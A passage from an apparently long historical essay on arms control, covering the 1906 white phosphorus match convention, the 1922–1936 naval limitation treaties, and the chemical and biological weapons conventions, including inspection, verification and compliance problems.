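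Britain's delegate declined to sign. A month later, the Labour MP David Shackleton asked the Home Secretary in the Commons why the delegate had declined and whether Britain would follow the seven signatories (Hansard, 1906). Until then, Britain had regulated match factories rather than banning white phosphorus. The Factory Acts of the 1890s required employers to report cases of the disease, and in 1898 a court fined the match company Bryant and May for "systematic neglect". Britain probably delayed a ban because the government relied on inspection and so saw less need for one, and because of the interests of match exporters.

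It lasted a little over two years. Britain notified the Swiss government that it was joining on 28 December 1908, in correspondence published by the UK Foreign Office (1909). But it joined only for Great Britain and Ireland, so the convention did not stop makers elsewhere in the empire from using white phosphorus. Canada joined in 1914 and Australia in 1919.

The convention came into force in 1912. The list of parties in *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, an entry in the Dutch government's Verdragenbank treaty database, shows that a country joining later had five years before the ban took effect there. Australia's accession in December 1919, for example, took effect in December 1924. The delay gave factories time to change their methods and use up their stocks, but it also let late joiners keep selling white phosphorus matches after other countries had stopped.

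A party to the convention could check imports fairly easily because white phosphorus remains in the finished match, where a chemist can find it. But cotton cloth looks the same whether a child or an adult spun the thread. Lawyers who opposed the American child labour law argued that goods made by children were "in no way different from articles made by others". Enforcing a rule about who made a product therefore requires visiting the factory, not just testing the goods at customs.

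The substitute also made the agreement easier to keep. In the first section's calculation, with a modest prize and a breach that stayed hidden for five periods, restraint was the better choice only if a government valued the next period at least 0.80 times as much as the present one. If a good substitute cuts the earnings from racing while others hold back from 4 to 3.2, that threshold falls to 0.62. The numbers are illustrative, but a maker who can sell a safe match at nearly the same profit has little reason to risk prosecution for selling a poisonous one.

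### The American match tax

The United States did not join the convention. American doctors had assured Alice Hamilton, a physician in Chicago, that the disease did not exist in the country because its match factories were so clean. In 1908 the investigator John Andrews showed her his report of more than 150 cases. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) reprints her recollection.

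Congress lacked clear power to forbid a factory to make something inside a state, as the child labour case would soon confirm, but it could tax. An act of 9 April 1912 taxed white phosphorus matches heavily enough to make them unsaleable. U.S. Internal Revenue's *Regulations Concerning White Phosphorus Matches Under Internal-Revenue Law* (1913) reprint the act, which applied only to the common poisonous form of phosphorus. After 1 July 1913, nobody in the United States made white phosphorus matches.

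The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on sesquisulfide matches, the substitute for white phosphorus matches. If Congress had taxed white phosphorus matches while that patent stood, Diamond's competitors would have had to buy a licence from Diamond or close. President Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and on 28 January 1911 it did. Every maker could then switch, and opponents of the tax could no longer say that Congress was creating a monopoly.

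Diamond deserves credit for releasing the patent, although it may also have benefited, because a company that wants to use a safer, more expensive material gains when the law stops its competitors from using a cheaper one. The release was not enough by itself. Appalachian History describes Congress as acting "promptly" afterward, but more than fourteen months passed in which manufacturers were allowed, but not required, to use the safe material.

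The match tax in effect banned white phosphorus matches nationwide, and Congress tried the same approach against child labour seven years later. The match tax may have lasted partly because the matches were themselves poisonous and could harm people far from the factory, whereas the Supreme Court majority in 1918 had objected that child-made goods were harmless in themselves.

### Whether trade drives standards down

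The Treaty of Versailles established the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919. Its founders started from the argument that the American government had made in court a year earlier. They wrote in the preamble to the ILO's constitution that any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle to other nations that want to improve their own. The treaty's labour section also listed the abolition of child labour among its urgent principles.

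At its first conference, in Washington in 1919, the ILO recommended that all its members join the match convention. Ten countries had ratified it by the outbreak of the First World War, and 13 more followed the recommendation, among them China, India and Japan, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). The recommendation probably helped, but countries also had less to lose by joining, because the substitute was twenty years old and makers who still used white phosphorus could no longer sell their matches in much of Europe or North America.

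The ILO's founders claimed that low standards in one country hold back others. People often make the stronger claim that governments competing for trade will keep cutting their standards in a "race to the bottom". The American evidence fits the founders' claim better. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that competition had led states to repeal good child labour laws, but they were arguing a case, and the number of states with such laws was still rising. More often, the threat of competition seems to have delayed improvements, as in North Carolina.

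Standards can also fall without any change in the law. Schuman describes reputable firms that felt they had to break child labour laws because their competitors did so without interference from inspectors. Investors may also look for places with weak rules. One study of Alabama found that mills whose owners lived in northern states employed twice as many children as other mills. This fits the fear that capital moves to where children may work, though the owners could equally have come for cheap adult labour or to be near the cotton.

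Many governments have since considered using access to their own markets to raise standards abroad. The Boston Fed's *Eliminating Child Labor* reports that Bangladeshi clothing manufacturers dismissed an estimated 50,000 children in 1993 because they feared that the US Congress would ban imports made with child labour. Congress never passed the bill, but the threat alone changed how factories in another country hired. Some of the children went into stone crushing, street hustling and prostitution, none of which produced exports. International agencies then urged the manufacturers to stop dismissing children until there was a safety net for them.

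## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Between 1922 and 1936, Britain, the United States and Japan, the three strongest naval powers, limited their battleships, even though most of their admirals still expected battleships to decide a war at sea. Governments that banned white phosphorus matches, by contrast, gave up a product that had a good substitute. The three countries were rivals, with no government above them and no inspectors. This is probably the clearest case of great powers halting an arms race by agreement, although part of the race moved to other types of ship, and the limits ended five years before Japan attacked the other two powers.

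### The battleship race

During and just after the First World War, Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history. Japan's parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which carried battleship guns but gave up some armour for speed. Britain, still the leading naval power, built the huge battlecruiser Hood. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, and that the navy took the largest share of the Japanese budget. Fanning argues that the United States could afford a naval race, but Japan and even Britain could not.

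American voters had little wish to pay for a naval race. The country was in recession, and Senator William Borah was pressing President Harding to call a disarmament conference. According to an article by the historian Roger Dingman for the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding planned to talk patiently to the other powers and threaten them with a race if they refused. On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference in Washington by listing the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. The threat was partly a bluff, since Hughes doubted that the public would support a large building programme.

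### The Washington terms

Five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) prints the text, which set these limits on total tonnage:

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
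| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The 1922 treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns of more than 8 inches in calibre. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not begin building any for ten years.

France and Italy could each begin new ships in 1927 and 1929. Britain got its exception through a bargain with the United States and Japan over the Mutsu, a new battleship that Japan refused to scrap. Japan kept the ship, the United States finished two battleships that were more than 90 per cent complete, and Britain could build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018). In return, all three scrapped more of their older ships.

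Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to strip its surplus ships of guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment. Within eighteen months it had to sink them or break them up, though it could keep one as a target. In November 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship Washington, which it had launched three years earlier. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) gives a rough estimate of over 1.6 million tons of ships to be scrapped.

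The treaty also closed some loopholes in the limits. The parties could not build oversized warships for countries outside the treaty or transfer their own warships to a foreign navy. They had to tell one another when they began a replacement ship and give its dimensions and tonnage.

### Why the rivals could agree

The treaty could list by name every capital ship the three main powers initially kept, because there were only 50. A new battleship took years to build and was over 600 feet long, so a government could hardly hide one until it was ready to fight. In terms of the first section's calculation, rivals would discover a breach before the cheater gained much from it.

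The agreement meant more because the three navies still wanted the battleships they gave up. All three planned for a decisive battle between capital ships, and all three began new ones in 1937, as soon as the limits had ended. They still valued battleships even though German submarines had done more damage in the war than German battleships, and American bombers had sunk an old German battleship in a test in 1921.

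The hardest question was Japan's share. Many Japanese admirals wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one, and Hughes offered 60 per cent. The gap in fighting strength would be larger than the gap in size in a model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, because a force's strength rises with the square of its size. A fleet 70 per cent as large as its opponent would have 49 per cent of its opponent's strength, and one 60 per cent as large would have only 36 per cent.

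Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 per cent in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. An American fleet sailing to fight Japan would arrive weaker because it would have nowhere nearby to repair and resupply. If it lost a seventh of its strength on the voyage, Japan's fleet would be 70 per cent as strong as the American one instead of 60.

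Codebreaking helped American negotiators get this bargain. Herbert Yardley, who ran a secret codebreaking office in New York, solved the Japanese delegation's cipher during the conference. Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, says the Americans learned that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were demanding. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) rates the decrypted messages as "of mixed importance", since some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had printed. The decrypts probably affected the ratio more than the decision to sign, because Japan had strong financial reasons to want a treaty.

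The powers also settled some of the disputes that might have led to war. Britain and Japan replaced their alliance, which had worried the Americans, with a four-power pact that also included the United States and France. Nine countries promised to respect China's territory. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) gives the American reasoning that better relations in the Far East would make war less likely and so permit a general limit on arms.

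### The race moves to cruisers

The naval race shifted to other ships almost at once. The treaty stopped most battleship building but left the navies with the same war plans, shipyards and designers. Admirals who could not have more battleships asked for cruisers, the next most powerful ships they could build in quantity.

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships too. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against submarines. According to Fanning, only an American guarantee of French security could have resolved the dispute, and the United States would not give one. The negotiators therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a country could have.

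Before the treaty, most cruisers weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons and mainly scouted for the battle fleet. Afterwards, navies treated the treaty's size limit as the standard size. Japanese admirals regarded cruisers with 8-inch guns as "semi-capital" ships that could help make up for their shortage of battleships.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Britain's wartime Hawkins class already weighed 9,750 tons, and in 1920 an American admiral proposed ten scout cruisers of 10,000 tons. Hughes based his ceiling on advice from the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory group, so he in effect set the limit at the size of ship his own navy wanted. A lower ceiling might have slowed the cruiser race more, but American officers would have opposed it because their ships had to cross the Pacific with few bases on the way.

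The shift to cruisers weakened the treaty but did not cancel its savings, because the new race was much cheaper than the old one. In 1924 Congress authorised eight large cruisers and at first paid for only two. All eight together would weigh less than two and a half battleships of the maximum size. Even with the fifteen more that Congress authorised in 1929, the total would weigh less than seven such battleships.

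### Battlecruisers into aircraft carriers

The treaty limited new aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, but let each power convert two capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons instead of scrapping them. The United States chose the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga. Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (2017) puts the cost of a conversion at $22 million, compared with $27 million for a new carrier. Japan converted the battlecruiser Akagi and the battleship Kaga, and Britain later converted the light battlecruisers Courageous and Glorious.

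These ships mattered because a navy has to operate carriers to learn how to use them. Lexington and Saratoga entered service in 1927. The USS Midway Museum's *The Lexington and Saratoga* describes how, by the early 1930s, their squadrons had worked out the basics of carrier operations, including how to move and park aircraft on a crowded flight deck.

The treaty made carriers more attractive in another way. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) points out that the signatories had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had used little of their carrier allowances. An admiral who wanted a large new ship in the 1920s had few choices other than a carrier. The freeze on bases also increased American demand for carriers, since a fleet without airfields in the western Pacific had to bring its own aircraft.

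But naval aviation did not depend on the treaty, since Britain, the United States and Japan all had a carrier in service or under construction before they signed. Shipscribe reproduces American carrier sketches, including five designs for a large purpose-built ship that predate the limits. The treaty also limited carrier building. Lexington and Saratoga took 66,000 tons of the American allowance, which left 69,000 for all later carriers combined, as *Carrier Evolution IV* notes. The Ranger of 1931, the first American ship designed as a carrier from the start, weighed only about 15,000 tons.

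The treaty therefore probably gave the American and Japanese navies large carriers several years early, while the advances in aircraft that made carriers decisive by 1942 would have come without it. The negotiators did not set out to favour air power, and the clause on conversions gives its purpose as saving money. They steered naval technology mostly by accident, because the treaty made large carriers cheap when another kind of large ship was unavailable.

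### Failure at Geneva, agreement in London

President Coolidge tried to extend the ratios to smaller warships at Geneva in 1927. France and Italy refused to take part. Britain wanted 70 cruisers and a limit on their size, while the Americans preferred fewer, larger ships with 8-inch guns. A ratio had worked for battleships because every navy wanted them for the same job. But Britain needed cruisers to guard trade routes, while the United States needed them to operate across an ocean, so equal tonnage did not give the two countries equal security.

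Poor preparation made things worse. No head of government staked much on success. Before the talks, an American admiral told the Japanese that if they rejected his ratio, they would face an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth". Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, dismissed the quarrel as one over "silly little cruisers".

The stock market crash of 1929 gave all three governments a new reason to save money. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936 and limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Dingman explains that Japan accepted little more than 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed not to finish its last ones until 1938, so Japan would have 72.2 per cent in 1935, just before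 the next conference. This time the British were reading both of the other delegations' messages.

The compromise nearly failed in Tokyo, where the navy's chief of staff, Katō Kanji, insisted on 70 per cent and Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's support to overrule him. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Katō and his allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy. A government can keep an agreement only while the people who favour it stay in power, and Japan's rivals could do little to protect the treaty's Japanese supporters.

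### Hidden tonnage and the end of the limits

Some signatories built ships heavier than the rules allowed. Somogyi and Blanton cite Italy's Trento- and Zara-class cruisers and its Littorio-class battleships, and say the battleships encouraged France to exceed the limits too.

Governments could easily count a rival's ships, but they had no reliable way to check how much each one weighed. Each government reported its own ships' weights, which included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel. An extra 1,000 tons would make a cruiser 600 feet long and 65 feet wide sit roughly fifteen inches deeper in the water, but her fuel could make a bigger difference, so an observer on the quay would learn little. Without a right to go aboard and examine a ship's plans, other governments could only suspect that she was too heavy. Building overweight ships gave a navy cruisers with more armour or speed, but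 it could not produce an extra battle fleet.

The limits ended because Japan openly withdrew from the treaties. After invading Manchuria in 1931 and leaving the League of Nations, it demanded the same limit as Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936, and the old limits lapsed on 31 December.

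Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches, but the lower gun limit depended on the other Washington powers accepting it, and Japan did not.

### Whether the restraint was worth it

None of the three main powers began a battleship between the signing of the Washington treaty and 1937, apart from the two that Britain was allowed. They spent less on their navies, and relations among them improved for most of the 1920s. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) cites the naval historian John Jordan's case for judging the treaty by its own limited aims, which it largely met. People usually call it a failure because the Second World War followed.

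Under the treaties, the United States gave up the right to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines. Samuel Eliot Morison, an admiral and the best-known historian of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties had left the islands defenceless and that his country should never have signed one. But Congress would probably not have paid to strengthen the bases anyway. For most of the 1920s it showed little enthusiasm even for the cruisers that the treaty left it free to build.

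The limits did not obviously favour Japan's preparations either. Hamaguchi had warned that Japan could not win an unrestricted race. The ratio held the United States, which had far more money and industry, to a fleet that Japan could partly match. After the war, many Japanese writers concluded that their country had prospered under the treaties and might have done better to keep them.

Japan's leaders gave up the treaties partly because the benefits had changed. In the 1920s governments thought cutting military spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s spending on warships seemed to revive a depressed economy. As in the first section's calculation, restraint became harder to sustain once an arms race did less harm. The ratio had also become a measure of national status, and extra security could not satisfy admirals who wanted formal equality.

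The historian John Kuehn defends the Washington treaty more strongly. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), an interview about his book, he argues that the freeze on bases pushed American planners to design a fleet that could fight across the Pacific without them, using floating dry docks and other mobile support. But in Britain, Dingman argues, the same limits reinforced the admirals' conservatism, and in Japan the struggle over ratios led the navy to spend too much on giant battleships and too little on defending merchant ships against submarines.

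Japan did gain from leaving the treaties. In 1937 and 1938 it laid down two fast 25,000-ton carriers, Shōkaku and Zuikaku, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. By then Britain and the United States were also free to build as many carriers as they liked, and they had known since 1934 that Japan planned to leave. Congress authorised one more, the Hornet, in 1938.

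## Chemical and biological weapons

At the Washington conference that limited battleships, Hughes also tried to ban poison gas. Governments later built two treaties on the same prohibition. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for almost twenty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, which has confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Several governments have still used chemical weapons since 1993, so inspection isn't enough to prevent their use.

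### From The Hague to Geneva

Governments first banned gas weapons at The Hague in 1899, when they agreed not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald explain in *Norms and Deterrence* that nobody had yet developed such a shell, and that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The United States refused to sign the declaration, which applied only to wars among its signatories and lapsed if a non-signatory joined the fighting.

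In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. The 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could claim to have complied with its wording. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Its enemies soon used gas too. Better wording would probably not have saved the ban, because both sides later fired gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited.

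After the war, chemical companies and the armies' gas departments in Britain and the United States warned of terrible gas attacks. The companies wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals, and the departments wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts. Price and Tannenwald argue that the campaign backfired because the fear it created led to new efforts to prohibit gas. At the Washington conference, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning only its use against cities. Hughes ignored them and persuaded the conference to adopt an absolute ban.

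France never ratified that treaty, so it did not take effect, but negotiators at Geneva used its clause on gas as the basis for a protocol in 1925. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. Many governments also reserved the right to respond to a gas attack with gas, so the protocol only barred them from using it first.

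The US Senate would not accept even this. Senator David Reed complained that the protocol would make American soldiers stab and shell their enemies "instead of blinding them for an hour or so". The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

Price and Tannenwald conclude that the prohibition depended a good deal on chance. Delegates in 1922 and 1925 could tell themselves that they were only repeating an old rule, and they would probably not have agreed without the 1899 declaration, even though it had failed completely in its first war.

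### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 not to use gas first. Each prepared for the other to break the promise, yet neither used gas on the battlefields of Europe. The German government murdered people with gas on an enormous scale in its extermination camps, so moral revulsion among its leaders can't explain their restraint in battle.

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against Soviet troops. Governments used gas where they had little reason to fear retaliation, as Italy did in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 and Japan did in China. British officials ignored reports of Japan's gas attacks in China because they feared that responding could lead Japan to attack India with gas.

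But governments could also retaliate for attacks on cities and merchant ships, and fear of this did not protect either for long. Price and Tannenwald ask why governments feared retaliation in kind so much more when the weapon was gas. They think years of public condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons, and they call the result a taboo. Their best evidence is that American forces in the Pacific used flamethrowers instead of gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where gas would have been effective and, they argue, Japan could not have retaliated in kind. But Japan had gas and could have used more of it against America's Chinese allies.

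*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, in which 24 per cent favoured using gas first against Japan and another 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation. Most accepted the rule against first use, though few rejected gas altogether. Some may have been repeating official policy, since the army had instructed its men on the subject.

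A third explanation is that gas did not suit the way armies wanted to fight. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) tests this by looking at accidents, since an army that wanted to use gas could have treated an accident as an excuse. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American supply ship at Bari, Italy. The ship was carrying mustard gas in case Germany used gas first. About 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers, many from contaminated air and water. The Allies did not blame Germany or retaliate. They tried to hide what had happened, and when that failed, they drafted a statement repeating that they would not use gas first.

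German officers behaved similarly. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in 1939, killing several German soldiers, the German command assumed Poland's leaders had not ordered it. General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and found twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds, but decided the evidence was too weak to act on.

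Britain responded very differently when twelve German bombers missed their targets in August 1940 and hit London, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. The Royal Air Force had believed in strategic bombing for twenty years and was already pressing for attacks on Germany. Gas had few such supporters. British officers disliked how it complicated the battlefield and brought in civilian chemists, while German generals wanted to advance quickly and thought gas would slow them down.

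Legro examines seven cases of submarine warfare, bombing and gas, and military culture correctly predicts all seven. The usual view of military organisations, that they push for escalation once a war has started, correctly predicts only three. The result is impressive, but Legro judged the cultures himself, after the events. Fear of retaliation could also explain some of the caution he attributes to culture. Halder, for example, seems to have worried that propaganda about Jasło would start a gas war.

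The three explanations are hard to separate because they work in the same direction. In the first section's calculation, low military value and public disgrace both reduce the gain from cheating (T), and retaliation lowers the payoff when both sides cheat (P). With R at 3 and a breach found after one period, lowering T from 4 to 3.5 and P from 1 to 0 reduces the weight a government must place on the next period to keep complying from 0.33 to 0.14.

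I think fear of retaliation and the poor fit between gas and military plans explain most of the restraint in Europe. The taboo explains more of what happened in the Pacific, and it probably contributed to the poor fit, since armies had less reason to plan around a weapon they might never be allowed to use. But the taboo did not protect everyone equally. Price and Tannenwald describe a rule that Europeans associated with wars between "civilized" countries, and Italy defended its conduct in Ethiopia by saying that Ethiopia was not civilized. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1988 its foreign minister told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because they lived on a peaceful continent.

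### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The 1993 convention, which took effect in 1997, bans developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Members must declare any weapons and weapons factories they have, then destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

The negotiators also had to deal with civilian factories, because many chemicals needed for weapons have ordinary uses. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. The strictest covers those with almost no peaceful use, and a country may keep only very small amounts for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. The other two cover chemicals that industry uses more widely. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must report to their governments,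 which pass the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check the figures.

A member that suspects another of cheating at an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection. The accused government cannot refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments probably feared that finding nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

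Members may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside the convention, and since 2000 the ban has also covered chemicals on the second schedule. This gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join. The main association of American chemical manufacturers supported ratification partly because its members would otherwise have lost sales abroad. The match convention of 1906 protected manufacturers from cheap imports only in their home markets, while the chemical convention also reduces foreign sales for companies whose countries stay outside.

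The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and an extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention.

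The United States and Russia destroyed chemical weapons that their armies had paid for and stored for decades, and each allowed foreign inspectors to watch. But the convention required less of a sacrifice than the tonnage destroyed might lead one to think, because the Cold War had ended and both countries still had nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons were also expensive to guard and increasingly dangerous to store.

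Chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned during the Second World War also remain in China. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them. The latest plan ends in 2027.

### Syria, Russia and the limits of inspection

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying nerve gas hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. The American government estimated that they killed more than 1,400 people. It threatened air strikes on Syria, whose president, Bashar al-Assad, then agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up his chemical weapons. By the following year, inspectors had verified the destruction of everything his government had declared.

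Soon after the attack, *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that it had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons, since both sides in Syria denied using gas and most of the world condemned it. But Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. Denials show that a government expects consequences if it admits what it did. Assad was fighting to survive and had Russia's protection, so he could withstand those consequences.

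Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria, and in 2021, years after the war's worst gas attacks, they suspended Syria's voting rights. Faster detection would have made little difference, because governments that knew about the attacks could not agree on what to do.

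Inspectors were able to confirm the chemical weapons that Assad declared, but they needed a new government to find much of what he hid. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors back. In January 2026 the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reported that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions in May. Syria began destroying them in August, its first such work since 2014, and has since regained its rights in the OPCW.

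Russia officially finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpile in 2017 but has been accused of using chemical weapons since then. In 2018, a nerve agent from the Novichok family poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. It later killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to him. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning by a similar agent in 2020. Britain blames Russia for both attacks and says it is highly likely that Russia killed Navalny with a toxin in 2024. Russia denies all of these accusations.

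Most of the allegations from Ukraine concern riot control agents such as tear gas. The convention lets police use these but bans them as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under attack may not know which gas they are breathing and may respond with something worse. *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* cites a Ukrainian claim that chemical attacks have affected almost 3,000 of the country's soldiers. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report accusing Russian forces of using riot control agents. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, says the OPCW's staff found that the report's methods met their standards. Britain is an ally of Ukraine and wants the OPCW to independently identify those responsible.

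OPCW members have imposed at least one small penalty on Russia. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Russia is still a member of the convention, and being kept off the council is unlikely to change how its army fights.

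The OPCW is also short of money because members, especially the United States, have not paid their dues on time. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October that it might have to cut back core activities, including its work in Syria.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

Governments dealt with biological weapons before chemical ones because biological weapons seemed easier to give up. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, after his advisers judged that germs were unreliable weapons and that nuclear weapons already deterred attack. Three years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

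Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could each veto any investigation.

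Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The Americans had ended their offensive programme, but without inspections they could not convincingly prove it.

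In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. The United States raised the matter with the Soviet Union the following year, but no outsider had the right to investigate.

For years, some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city. The team found that at least 66 people had died, and that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Outsiders waited more than thirteen years for good evidence about the programme's most visible accident.

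Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989 and told Britain much more about the programme. In the first section's calculation, with a prize of 4, the required weight on the next period rises to 0.95 if a breach stays secret for twenty periods. The Soviet leaders could reasonably expect to cheat for a long time.

Yeltsin ordered the programme to end, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, before outsiders had entered Russia's main military laboratories.

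### Why biology is harder to inspect

A military stockpile of gas runs to hundreds or thousands of tonnes, which inspectors can weigh and watch being destroyed. Biological agents are alive or come from living things, so a government could destroy its whole stock and later make more from a small sample. Inspectors therefore learn much less from measuring a biological stockpile. Equipment for a biological weapons programme also looks much like equipment for making vaccines, and researchers may study dangerous germs to defend against them, so inspectors often have to judge what a laboratory's staff intend to do.

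The use of biological weapons is also harder to prove than the use of chemical weapons. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, which made the Soviet story about meat believable. Nobody could mistake a nerve gas attack for an ordinary illness for long.

Members of the convention nevertheless tried to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators said the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and visits could expose companies' trade secrets and American research on defences against germ weapons. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits, whereas chemical companies had helped design the inspections in their own industry.

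The first objection was partly right, since visits to declared laboratories would probably not have uncovered a programme hidden elsewhere. But Assad also hid chemical weapons from the OPCW, yet few people conclude that the chemical convention would be better without inspectors. Supporters of the protocol hoped to make cheating riskier and more expensive, not impossible. The negotiations collapsed, and the biological convention has a small support office instead of an inspectorate.

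Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions can't show exactly how much difference inspections make, because the weapons differ so much. There is no well-documented case of a member of the biological convention using biological weapons in war since it took effect, even though it has no inspectors. Germs act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, so commanders have less reason to want them. Inspections probably made the greatest difference to the destruction of chemical stockpiles, since neither the United States nor Russia would have destroyed so much without being able to check on the other.

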